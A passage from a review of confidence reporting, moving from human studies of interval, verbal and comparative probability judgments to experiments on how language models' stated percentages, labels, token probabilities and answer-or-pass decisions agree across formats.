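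The question format can even determine whether two groups seem to differ in confidence. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, found that people's certainty about their answers increased with age. This increase was strongest when participants gave probabilities and absent when they gave confidence intervals.

### A sampling account of narrow intervals

Juslin and his colleagues proposed the *naïve sampling model* to explain why someone would give a sensible probability but a much too narrow interval for the same quantity. The model assumes that people remember a few similar cases accurately but treat them as if they represented all such cases. *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) sets out the model in full.

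A person estimating Burma's population might recall the populations of four other Asian countries. If the experimenter asks for the probability that Burma's population is between 25 and 60 million, and one of the four countries is in that range, he answers 25%. This estimate is crude but on average about right. If the experimenter asks for an interval instead, he takes the limits from the same four numbers, and the interval is usually too narrow.

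The 100% interval shows why. Let a person recall $n$ countries and give the range from the smallest population to the largest. Burma is then one more country from the same group, and it falls outside the range only if it is the smallest or the largest of all $n+1$. Since each country is equally likely to be in either position,

$$P(\text{Burma falls inside}) = 1 - \frac{2}{n+1} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

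With three countries this is 1/2, which agrees with a simulation by Hansson and colleagues using 188 real countries. With seven it is 3/4, and he would need 39 to reach 95%. Psychologists often find 40%, which is between the values for two and three countries, so either people recall very few cases or something else also narrows their intervals.

Intervals with lower stated confidence have the same problem. Small samples tend to be less spread out than their population, and their centre often differs from the population's. For a normal distribution and four recalled cases, Hansson and colleagues calculate that a 50% interval captures 39% of the true values if its centre is correct, and 34% once they allow for errors in the centre.

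The model predicts that people should be much better calibrated when they judge an interval that someone else produced. Hansson and colleagues tested this with 40 undergraduates. Half of them produced 50%, 75% and 100% intervals for the populations of countries, 40 at each level. Each of the others saw one producer's intervals and gave the probability that each interval contained the true figure. The judges' overconfidence averaged about 0.1, significantly less than the producers'. Since both groups dealt with the same intervals, the judges must have given them lower probabilities than the producers had claimed.

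The judges then produced their own intervals for the same countries and were about as overconfident as the people who had produced the original ones, so the judges were probably not just more cautious people. *Subjective probability intervals* (2004) reports two further experiments in which judging intervals "almost abolished" the overconfidence that came from producing them.

Later evidence also supports the idea that people base their answers on a few cases they recall on the spot. In four experiments by Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013), people who were estimating single values sometimes guessed values that they demonstrably knew to be the least likely. A small sample from memory can easily produce such a guess, which is hard to explain if people use everything they know.

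Hansson and colleagues point out that the gap between formats would disappear if the judges recalled the same countries as the producers. A person who based a 100% interval on three countries, and then judged it using the same three, would find all of them inside and give it 100% again, so their confidence would be the same in both formats and too high in both.

### Words against numbers

When people express confidence in words, the listener has to guess what the words mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* takes its human benchmark from Mosteller and Youtz, who combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions. They found that different populations broadly agreed on the average meaning of most expressions. The main exception was "possible". Some people put it near 0% and others near 50%, so its average of about 37% doesn't describe either group.

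Words that look like opposites are not exact opposites either. In the same benchmark, the average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, not 100, and those for "probable" and "improbable" add up to 84. A consistent speaker who calls an answer "likely" and its denial "unlikely" will therefore look inconsistent if both words are converted to these averages. People also translate negative expressions into numbers less precisely than positive ones.

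To reduce this problem, Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) had each analyst choose a small personal vocabulary and put it on a numerical scale before using it. Another remedy is to print the number. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 participants probabilities in words, in numbers or in both, and measured how well their interpretations matched an official scheme that assigns a numerical range to each phrase. Interpretations matched the scheme better when participants saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone. Numbers also made it easier to tell low probabilities from high ones.

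People often express probabilities in words, and they are not necessarily hiding a number when they do. Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, found that people tended to prefer words when giving a probability and numbers when receiving one, a pattern they called the *preference paradox*. The preference for giving probabilities in words is less certain than the name suggests. Juanchich and Sirota (2019), in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, conclude that earlier research using various methods had not clearly shown which form speakers prefer.

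Verbal and numerical replies may also measure somewhat different things. Windschitl and Wells (1996), in *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty*, compared replies such as "very likely" with ones such as "80% chance" in three experiments. The verbal replies changed more in response to manipulations meant to alter people's sense of uncertainty. They also better predicted people's preferences among uncertain options and what people intended to do.

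If you hold 22 raffle tickets and other people hold 56, your chance of winning is 22/78, or 28%, however the other tickets are distributed. In experiments that Windschitl and Wells published in 1998, people felt more certain of winning when several rivals held the other tickets in equal shares than when one rival held most of them. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* reports that the way the tickets were distributed affected people's non-numeric ratings and their decisions, but not the probabilities they stated.

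Windschitl and Wells propose that asking for a number makes people reason deliberately and apply rules, while much everyday behaviour depends on quick intuition. In the raffle, the rule is to divide 22 by 78. Windschitl (1996) tested this idea in five experiments in *Investigating people's uncertainty without changing it*. If they are right, asking for a number can change a person's state of mind as well as record it, and the answer may be more accurate but less useful for predicting what the person will do.

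The choice between words and numbers doesn't always matter, however. *Preference and Belief* (1991) describes an experiment by Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten in which people put a cash value on gambles. They gave roughly the same values whether the gambles' probabilities appeared as numbers, as shaded parts of a circle or as phrases such as "highly improbable". The experimenters supplied these probabilities, whereas in the experiments by Windschitl and Wells people reported their own uncertainty.

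### Comparing against rating

The format effects that change the ranking of a person's answers are the most troublesome for the invariance argument. Psychologists first found such changes in preferences. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, by Slovic and Lichtenstein, reports three experiments in which people chose between two bets and later put a price on each. One bet had the higher chance of winning and the other offered more money. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called *preference reversal*.

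Fox and Levav (2000), in *Familiarity Bias and Belief Reversal in Relative Likelihood Judgment*, describe a later example with two gambles, a 31% chance of $16 and a 97% chance of $4. The expected winnings are $4.96 and $3.88. Most people put a higher price on the first gamble but preferred to receive the second. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they name a price in dollars, and more on the chance of winning when they choose.

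In *Effects of probability mode on preference reversal*, González-Vallejo and Wallsten (1992) found the usual preference reversals when chances were given in numbers, but significantly fewer when they were given in words. Six analysts estimated the chances of events in both forms, and 60 other people used the estimates to choose between lotteries and bid for them.

In one of their experiments on beliefs, Fox and Levav asked 135 business students at Duke University about upcoming matches against a local rival, the University of North Carolina (UNC). The students knew a lot about basketball and very little about fencing. One group said which was more likely, a Duke win in men's basketball or a Duke win in men's fencing, and 75% chose basketball. The other group compared UNC wins in the same two matches, and 44% chose basketball. If Duke is more likely to win at basketball than at fencing, UNC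 must be less likely to win at basketball than at fencing, so the two basketball shares should add up to about 100%. They added up to 119%, because students tended to call the familiar sport "more likely" whichever team the question named.

Fox and Levav explain this with *support theory*, in which people judge an event by the strength of the evidence they can think of for and against it. Let $s(H)$ be the support for an event and $s(\bar{H})$ the support against it. A simple form of their model ranks events by

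$$\frac{s(H)}{s(\bar{H})^{w}},$$

where $w$ is the weight of the opposing evidence. When people give probabilities, $w = 1$. When they decide which of two events is more likely, $w$ is smaller, because they concentrate on evidence for the events that the question names.

For example, suppose a student has support of 6 for a Duke basketball win and 4 against it, and 2 for a Duke fencing win and 1 against it. She gives basketball a probability of $6/10 = 60\%$ and fencing a higher one, $2/3 = 67\%$. When she compares the two directly, with $w = 1/2$, basketball scores $6/\sqrt{4} = 3$ and fencing scores $2/\sqrt{1} = 2$, so she says that a basketball win is more likely. Fox and Levav call this a *belief reversal*. In further studies, they found that more people picked the familiar event in a direct comparison than gave it the higher probability.

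The student in this example is sincere both times. She doesn't meet the condition that all her reports express the same degree of belief, because each question makes her weigh the evidence differently. Ranking a model's answers by confidence also involves direct comparisons, so answers on familiar topics might rank higher for a similar reason.

### Using the human results as a baseline

Sincere people show all these effects, so a format effect in a language model does not by itself show that the model is insincere or that training gave it a false hedge. Any of the five explanations in the previous section could account for the effect.

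The human results give some idea of which effects to expect in models. People's overconfidence differs only slightly between the half-range and full-range formats, so a large difference between similar formats in a model would be unusual by human standards. The largest human effect comes from interval production, which is not among the five formats compared here. If models resemble people, their comparisons should favour familiar subjects, and their verbal reports may follow behaviour more closely than their percentages do. But the human experiments mostly report average overconfidence or the share of people who chose each option. They don't give a rank correlation between, say, percentages and labels across the same questions, so they offer no direct counterpart to the correlations that researchers report for models.

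The comparison with people fails mainly because people remember their earlier answers. Someone who has just said 70% may try to be consistent with it, or may have thought more about the question since. Psychologists therefore often use a separate group for each format, as Fox and Levav did with the Duke and UNC questions. This design shows an inconsistency in the group but doesn't identify any individual who holds both views.

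A model can answer in each format in a new conversation, with no memory of its earlier answers. Fatigue, a change of mind or an attempt to match an earlier reply therefore cannot explain any gap between formats.

Repeating the requests removes random error but not bias. A person with no memory of earlier attempts might recall three random countries each time and give the range of their values as a 100% interval. About half of these intervals would miss the true value. A model could have a similar bias in one format, and it would appear in every new conversation.

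## Experiments on words and percentages

Percentages alone already show a bias of this kind, because language models report a few round numbers far more often than others. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and popular misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers.

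The confidence scores the models gave most often were also too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, gave a score of 100 for 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, gave 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, report an even smaller set of numbers. When Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight different percentages to state its confidence, and it gave exactly 95% more than half the time. They saw the same pattern in four datasets and two models.

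With so few values, a technical choice in the scoring can determine which confidence measure looks best. One common score uses a curve of the model's accuracy as it rejects more of its least confident answers. Eight values give only a few points on that curve. When Merdjanovska and colleagues changed how they joined the points, a method based on agreement among repeated answers went from best to worst.

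They also found that the model's probabilities for the digits it might write contain more information than the number it does write. Suppose a model gives "95" a probability of 0.6 and "85" a probability of 0.4 on one question, and 0.9 and 0.1 on another. It will usually write 95 both times, but the weighted averages are 91 and 94. In their tests, using these weighted averages instead of the written percentages improved the score by 2.3 points.

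This crowding only moderately limits how well percentages can agree with another format. Even with 68.4% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports tied at 100, its percentages could still reach a rank correlation of about 0.82 with a measure that had no ties.

### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang also tested whether models report confidence better on other scales. They rescaled every report to run from 0 to 1 and counted it as "high" if it was above a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95. Their main measure, *meta-d′*, is the z-score of the share of right answers given with high confidence, minus the z-score of the same share for wrong answers. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones get high confidence, the z-scores are about 1 and 0, so meta-d′ is about 1. They then divided meta-d′ by a similar score for the task itself, to allow for its difficulty. This ratio is 0 when confidence is unrelated to correctness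 and 1 when it reflects all the information the model had for the task.

All six models, and a seventh that Dai and Wang added for this test, had a higher ratio on a scale of 0–20 than on 0–100. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The gains were just as large when Dai and Wang made these two models' output more random. Every model had its lowest meta-d′ on a scale of 0–5.

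The fixed cut-off for high confidence, 0.9, makes this comparison harder to interpret. Only a 5 exceeds it on the 0–5 scale and only a 10 on the 0–10 scale, but both 19 and 20 exceed it on the 0–20 scale. Some of the 0–20 scale's advantage might therefore come from where the cut-off falls. Dai and Wang leave an analysis of every cut-off to future work.

They also moved the ends of the scale, so that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty. The models' reports clustered even more closely near the top, when they should have spread over the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered about 12 points on the 0–100 scale but only about 3 on the 60–100 scale, and its ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. The cut-off probably exaggerates this fall too. A report of 95 becomes 0.95 on the ordinary scale but $(95-60)/40 = 0.875$ on the shorter one, so a model that kept writing 95 would move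 from high confidence to low.

The models still preferred round numbers on scales that Dai and Wang designed to discourage this. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five made up 71% to 83% of each model's reports, although only about a fifth of the whole numbers in that range are multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, 9% to 21% of reports fell clearly outside the permitted range. Even changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–97 lowered every model's ratio by 0.02.

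The models apparently treat numbers such as 90 and 95 partly as fixed expressions of confidence, much like verbal labels, rather than as positions on the scale they were given. Dai and Wang suggest that this happens because such numbers are common in training text, but they didn't compare base models with tuned ones, so later training could also have caused or strengthened the tendency.

### Rewording the request

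Xia and colleagues measured how much a confidence report changes when the prompt changes but the answer keeps its meaning. For question *i*, let $c_{i1}, \ldots, c_{iM}$ be the confidence values under *M* versions of the prompt. Their *robustness* score is

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{SD}(c_{i1}, \ldots, c_{iM}),$$

where SD is the standard deviation and *N* is the number of questions. A model that gives the same confidence under every version scores 1. The lowest possible score is 0.5, not 0, because the standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5.

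Xia and colleagues tested 11 models on four sets of short factual questions. They first varied only the request for an answer, using ten versions such as "Answer the question as short as possible", and kept the later request for confidence the same. Robustness averaged 0.986. They point out that this is not very surprising. The model usually gave the same answer each time, so its input when stating its confidence hardly changed.

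They then tested seven versions of the request for confidence itself. Three asked for a probability on different scales (0–1, 0–100% and 0–10), and two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The sixth offered 13 expressions from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain", and the seventh offered the same expressions as lettered options. Robustness fell to 0.913 on average, and to 0.895 on the set of questions with the lowest accuracy.

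A score of 0.913 allows large differences between reports. It corresponds to an average standard deviation of 0.087. A standard deviation can be at most half the range, so the highest and lowest of the seven reports on a question must differ by at least 17 percentage points on average. Part of that difference comes from converting words to numbers. This study counts "likely" as 0.70, so if a model calls an answer likely and also gives it 95%, the two reports are recorded as 25 points apart, whatever probability the model would assign to the word "likely".

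Xia and colleagues also correlated the seven versions with each other for selected models. The numerical versions agreed more closely with each other than with the verbal ones. Larger models were more consistent, and models with 32 billion parameters or fewer had particular trouble with the lettered expressions.

Averages can also hide large changes on individual questions. Mistral-123B answered a question about the chemical element with the symbol Ti under ten versions of the answer prompt. Its answers all had the same meaning, but it stated 100% confidence five times and 0% five times, which gives the minimum robustness of 0.5. On a question about electrodes, Qwen2.5-14B gave the correct answer and stated 95% confidence under all ten versions, but its P(True) was 1 under five of them and 0 under the other five. The two measures therefore agreed closely or conflicted, depending on the version.

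Robustness doesn't measure whether the reports are informative either. The simulated estimator that gave every answer 0.5 would have a robustness of 1. Real models' percentages are also insensitive to the answer, to some extent. When Xia and colleagues sampled several answers to one question, answers with different meanings differed in stated confidence by only about 6 points more than answers with the same meaning. For P(True), the figure was about 23 points. Stated percentages may look steady partly because they depend only weakly on the answer.

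### Percentages, labels and passes for the same answers

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, by Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, contains the most direct test of agreement between formats. They *preregistered* the experiment, meaning they fixed their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. They used five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics problems, for a total of 15,000 answers across the five models.

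For each answer, they asked for confidence in three formats:

- *Percentage*: a whole number from 0 to 100.
- *Label*: one of five, from "certain" through "fairly confident", "somewhat unsure" and "mostly guessing" to "no idea".
- *Answer or pass*: one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass.

As mentioned earlier, every pair of formats fell well short of the required rank correlation of 0.60:

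| Pair of formats | Rank correlation | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage and label | 0.126 | 0.60 |
| Percentage and answer-or-pass | -0.069 | 0.60 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 | 0.60 |

Of the 15,000 reported percentages, 13,121 were 90 or higher. In 26.8% of those cases, or about 3,500, the model passed under the scoring rule from the quiz example. The cut-off for answering under that rule is two thirds, so a model maximizing its expected score based on its stated percentage would have answered every time.

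Noise alone could explain the weak correlation between percentages and labels only if nearly all the variation within each format were random. If the two formats measured exactly the same beliefs, a correlation of 0.126 would require an average reliability (the geometric mean) of only 0.126. The authors haven't excluded this, because they don't report how often a repeated request gave the same reply. But noise can't explain the negative correlation between percentages and answer-or-pass decisions, which has a 95% confidence interval from -0.111 to -0.030, because independent noise pulls a positive correlation towards zero but not below it.

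Crowding can't explain the negative correlation either. The reported figures imply that the models passed on between 23% and 36% of all questions. If those passes had fallen on the answers with the lowest percentages, the correlation would have been about 0.5 or higher, even with most of the percentages tied. However, the ties and the two-valued format make 0.60 a very demanding requirement for this pair. A model could fail it without contradicting itself, but its correlation would still be clearly positive.

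Pooling is a more serious problem. The authors report one correlation per pair, without a breakdown by model or by set of questions, and differences between models can distort it. For example, suppose a small model states 100% for everything and passes on half of the questions, while a larger one states 90% for everything and never passes. In the pooled data, higher percentages go with more passes, so the correlation is negative. But neither model ranked its own questions inconsistently, because each gave them all the same percentage.

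In the same experiment, the raw correlation between the models' verbal confidence and a measure taken from inside the models was 0.086. After the researchers recalibrated both measures separately for each model and set of questions, the pooled correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of this increase to differences in difficulty between the sets, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the two measures agreed on individual questions.

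The choice of models also limits the result, since all five belong to one family and are small by current standards. Xia and colleagues found less consistency between prompts in smaller models, so larger ones might have done better here. Some of the models may also have misunderstood the scoring rule, in which case their passes would be weak evidence of their confidence. One of the five, a base model, used essentially only the labels "certain" and "no idea", and it is unclear whether the correlations include it.

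The part of the experiment most relevant to trained artifacts couldn't be run. It would have compared that base model with its instruction-tuned version, to see whether training had changed how well the model's verbal reports matched its other behaviour. The experiment's rules required labels to take at least three different values, so the base model's labels had to be excluded from all six sets of questions.

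On 842 test questions where all the measures were available, 28% of answers were right, so a constant forecast of 28% would have a Brier score of 0.202. The labels scored 0.171 after recalibration, and agreement among ten sampled answers scored 0.147. The labels did better than the constant forecast, but some of that improvement may only reflect which sets of questions were hard, because the authors recalibrated each set separately.

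Ghosh, Kumar and Garg also looked for excessive hedging, which they defined as a low label on an answer that the model gave consistently. With a cut-off at 0.5, they found 90 such cases and 9 of the opposite kind. Recalibration had pushed the labels below 0.5 almost everywhere, so cases of the opposite kind could hardly occur. Without a cut-off, the average difference between label and consistency was -0.006, and the apparent excess of hedging disappeared.

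### How 0.913 and 0.126 can both be true

Xia and colleagues found high robustness across prompts, but in the Qwen2.5 experiment the rank correlation between percentages and labels was near zero. These findings are compatible because robustness depends on how far apart the reports are, while rank correlation depends only on how they order the questions. When most reports are near 95%, changes of two or three points barely affect robustness but can completely reorder the questions.

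Here is an invented example with six questions, ranked from lowest confidence to highest:

| Question | Format A | Format B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 95% | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 93% | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 95% | 94% | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 96% | 93% | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 97% | 96% | 6 | 5 |

The two reports on a question differ by either one or three points. The standard deviation of two numbers is half their difference, so it averages one point, or 0.01, and robustness is 0.99. The squared differences in rank add up to 30, which gives

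$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 30}{6 \times 35} = 0.14.$$

Lowering every report in format B by 17.4 points raises the average standard deviation to 0.087 and reduces robustness to 0.913, but the rank correlation remains 0.14. If each report in format B were instead exactly 17.4 points below the format A report for the same question, robustness would again be 0.913, but the rank correlation would be 1. Robustness can therefore be 0.913 whether the two formats agree perfectly about the order of the questions or barely agree at all.

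The two experiments also differed in their prompts and models. Five of the seven prompts used by Xia and colleagues asked for a number, and none asked the model to answer or pass. Their models were mostly larger. But even without these differences, the high robustness would not be evidence against the low correlations.

A low rank correlation matters less to a user when the confidence reports are close together. Someone who reads 93% in one format and 96% in the other will probably act the same way, even if the questions rank differently by confidence. The 3,500 passes on answers with at least 90% confidence matter more, because the model withheld answers it had rated almost certain.

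### The model's own answer and a user's answer

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and placed each of the four options in turn in either the model's chat message or the user's. They then measured the model's confidence that the answer was correct, using P(True), a percentage or one of seven labels.

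Six open models were more confident when the answer appeared in their own message. The increase averaged 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for labels. The researchers call this *ownership bias*. They found it on other tasks too, and in GPT-5.2:

| Questions | P(True) | Percentage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with options | +15.8 | +18.1 | +26.8 |
| MMLU without options | +7.5 | +16.5 | +19.6 |
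| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +19.5 | +10.1 | +13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +9.4 | +8.0 | +10.9 |
| MMLU with options, GPT-5.2 | +7.6 | +11.2 | +22.2 |

The size of the bias depended on the format, but no format was always the most affected. Labels changed most on MMLU, while P(True) changed most on the mathematics questions. Individual models differed even more. On MMLU, Qwen3-30B's confidence rose by 7 points in P(True), 35 in percentages and 46 in labels. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's confidence rose by 11 points in P(True), 1.5 in percentages and 2.5 in labels. The format that appears most sensitive to the source of an answer can therefore depend on which model is tested.

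Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats whatever appears in its own message as something it had good reason to write. That would be sensible for an answer the model had really chosen, because its choice is some evidence that it considered the answer likely. But in this test the researchers had inserted all four options, three of them wrong. The models gave some wrong options close to 0% when they appeared to come from the user and up to 60% when they appeared to be the model's own.

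Chat models often agree too readily with users. If that tendency had been the main influence, confidence should have been higher for the user's answers, but the effect was in the opposite direction.

The two prompts put the answer in different positions, but one also asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so part of the effect may come from the word "your". Whether the effect comes from position or wording doesn't matter much for comparisons between formats. A researcher who asks for a percentage for "your answer" and then has the model judge "the proposed answer" as true or false has changed both the format and the apparent source of the answer. Some of the resulting gap could be ownership bias.

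Attributing answers to the user instead of the model reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the format, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

The same experiment compared calibration across formats for identical answers. In five of the six tuned models in their normal chat setting, P(True) had the lowest calibration error. Labels had a lower error than percentages in five of the six. For Qwen3-30B, the errors were 0.19 for P(True), 0.57 for labels and 0.68 for percentages. The advantage of labels over percentages is hard to interpret, because a model that gives "high" instead of 95% is counted as 0.83, so the conversion alone lowers its recorded confidence.

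### Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities

Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether a model's statements or its token probabilities better predict its errors. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that further training could teach a model to state probabilities that matched its accuracy well. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their answer probabilities, even without such training. That same year, Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was too high and less useful than agreement among sampled answers. They suggested that models might be imitating how people express confidence.

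Kim and Kang offer one reason for such conflicting results. In their experiment, described earlier, the average AUROC of the token probabilities rose from 0.568 after a bare question to 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The stated probabilities, which were the same in both comparisons, had an AUROC of 0.702, so they did better than the token probabilities in the first comparison and worse in the second.

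This comparison covered 20 combinations of a model and a dataset. The better measure changed in 13 of them when judged by AUROC, and in 8 of those the evidence was strong enough to rule out chance. It changed in 8 when judged by calibration error, all with strong evidence.

The effect barely showed in the average calibration error of the token probabilities, which was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt. The probabilities were usually too low after the bare question and always too high after the original prompt. Two formats can therefore have similar calibration errors even when the model is underconfident in one and overconfident in the other.

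The rule for marking answers can also affect the result. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. When they required an exact match, the difference in calibration error between the stated and token probabilities changed by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. The stricter rule lowered measured accuracy. After the bare question, this brought accuracy closer to the token probabilities, which had been too low, and further from the stated probabilities, which had been too high.

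Kim and Kang then inserted answers they had chosen and had the models state only a probability. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the models were 11.4 points more confident in the dataset's main form of the answer than in the first alternative listed, although both were correct. The main form was usually the one the models would have written themselves. A percentage for one spelling and a label for another could therefore indicate different levels of confidence even if the formats had no effect.

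The stated probabilities barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones. On average, the models gave the reference answer a probability only 5.6 percentage points higher than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The two answers got the same probability in 46% of these pairs, and the wrong one got a higher probability in 22%. Answers taken from unrelated questions averaged only 18.3%, so the models were not giving every answer a high probability.

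When a model had answered a question wrongly, it rated its own wrong answer 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer. The prompt didn't identify the source of either answer, so a label such as "your answer" can't explain this preference. Kim and Kang suggest that its own answer may be more believable to the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' result needs a different explanation, because they tested the same options in both positions. A model can therefore favour an answer because it would have chosen that answer, and also because the answer appears in its own message.

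## Experiments on yes/no decisions, multiple-choice answers and rankings

In the Qwen2.5 experiment, models often passed on answers they had rated at 90% confidence or more. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind gave larger models a similar choice in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Their confidence ratings mostly predicted fairly well when they would pass, but were much worse at predicting which answers were right.

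### Rating an answer and then deciding whether to give it

Kumaran began with four models that answered without first writing out any reasoning: Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B from Google, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. They answered short factual questions with four options, adapted from a test called SimpleQA, and ten-option science and mathematics questions from a test called MMLU-Pro. This made eight combinations of model and question set. Every question went through three steps, with a separate request each time:

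1. The model chose an option and wrote only its number. Kumaran recorded the option probability.
2. The model saw the question with its own answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct. It did this once with ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and once with a whole number from 0 to 100.
3. The model saw the question and its answer again, and either showed the answer to an imaginary user or passed. The prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

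Nothing in the first two steps mentioned the third.

The raw option probabilities were far too high, so Kumaran flattened them by *temperature scaling*, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. He chose $T$ for each combination using a separate set of questions, and the values ranged from 3.4 to 7.8. With $T = 4$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.76 and 0.24.

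The models passed on between 6% and 83% of the questions. All of them passed more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but the difference was sometimes small. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 passed on 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones, while on MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 passed on 40.5% of its wrong answers and 18.1% of its right ones.

To compare how well a rating predicts the two outcomes, Kumaran defined a *decision–truth gap*:

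$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pass}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}.$$

The first term is the chance that a randomly picked answer the model gave has higher confidence than one it withheld. The second is the usual AUROC for right and wrong answers. For Gemma 4's labels on SimpleQA, the two values were 0.80 and 0.53, a gap of 0.26 before rounding. Across all the combinations, the results were:

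| Confidence measure | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Gap above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 | 7 of 8 |
| Numbers from 0 to 100 | 0.50 to 0.68 | +0.20 | 6 of 7 |
| Option probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.018 | 2 of 8 |

(The gaps for numbers leave out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, which gave 100 more than 98% of the time.)

Kumaran also correlated the three measures with each other. Unlike the correlations from the Qwen2.5 experiment, these come from each model and question set separately, so differences between models can't distort them:

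| Pair of measures | Range of rank correlations | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and numbers | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Labels and option probability | 0.17 to 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Numbers and option probability | -0.11 to 0.51 | 0.36 |

The typical correlation between labels and numbers is about three times the 0.126 from the Qwen2.5 models, but no pair reached 0.60 in any combination. It is unclear how much of the shortfall is noise, because these four models ran with randomness switched off, which hides how much their reports would change under a slight rewording.

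Ties explain some of the lowest correlations. On MMLU-Pro, 98.6% of Gemma 4's usable confidence numbers were tied at 100, so their correlation with an untied measure could not exceed about 0.20. Their correlation with option probability was 0.10.

The mismatch between Gemma 3's labels and numbers on MMLU-Pro is harder to dismiss. Its labels predicted its passes with an AUROC of about 0.7, while its numbers did no better than chance, and the correlation between labels and numbers was 0.03. But it gave a usable number for only 307 of the 500 questions, so it may have had trouble with the request for a number.

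Labels predicted the models' decisions better in some cases, and numbers did in others. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's labels predicted its passes better than its numbers did (0.80 against 0.61), but Qwen3's numbers predicted its passes better than its labels did (0.88 against 0.65). A researcher who tested only labels could therefore conclude that Gemma 4's ratings match its behaviour better than Qwen3's do, while one who tested only numbers could conclude the opposite.

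### Readiness to answer or a noisy estimate?

The gap could mean that a rating mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer, which is Kumaran's view. But a gap would also appear if the rating were only a rough estimate of correctness and the model declined to answer whenever that estimate fell below a threshold.

Even a perfectly calibrated and honest model would have a gap. Suppose it gives 90% to ten answers, of which nine are right, and 60% to another ten, of which six are right. It passes on everything below 70%. Its confidence predicts its passes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because one of the 90% answers is wrong and six of the 60% answers are right. The gap is 0.30, larger than the median gap for either labels or numbers.

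To separate the two readings, Kumaran used option probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness. For each combination, he fitted a straight line that predicted the rating from the option probability, and subtracted the prediction from the actual rating. He then tested what the remainder, or *residual*, predicted. He reasoned that if the rating is a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual is noise and should predict nothing. If the rating also reflects readiness to answer, the residual should predict passes but not correctness.

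The labels fitted the second pattern. Their residuals predicted passes in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness only at about chance (median 0.49). When he instead removed from the option probability whatever it shared with the labels, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and passes (0.63).

The size of the effect varied widely. On SimpleQA, removing the shared part barely changed how well Gemma 4's labels predicted its passes (from 0.80 to 0.77), but eliminated most of the predictive power of GPT-4o's labels (from 0.71 to 0.54).

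The test assumes that option probability captures nearly all the information about correctness in the rating. This is plausible for these four models because the residual labels showed no consistent relation to correctness.

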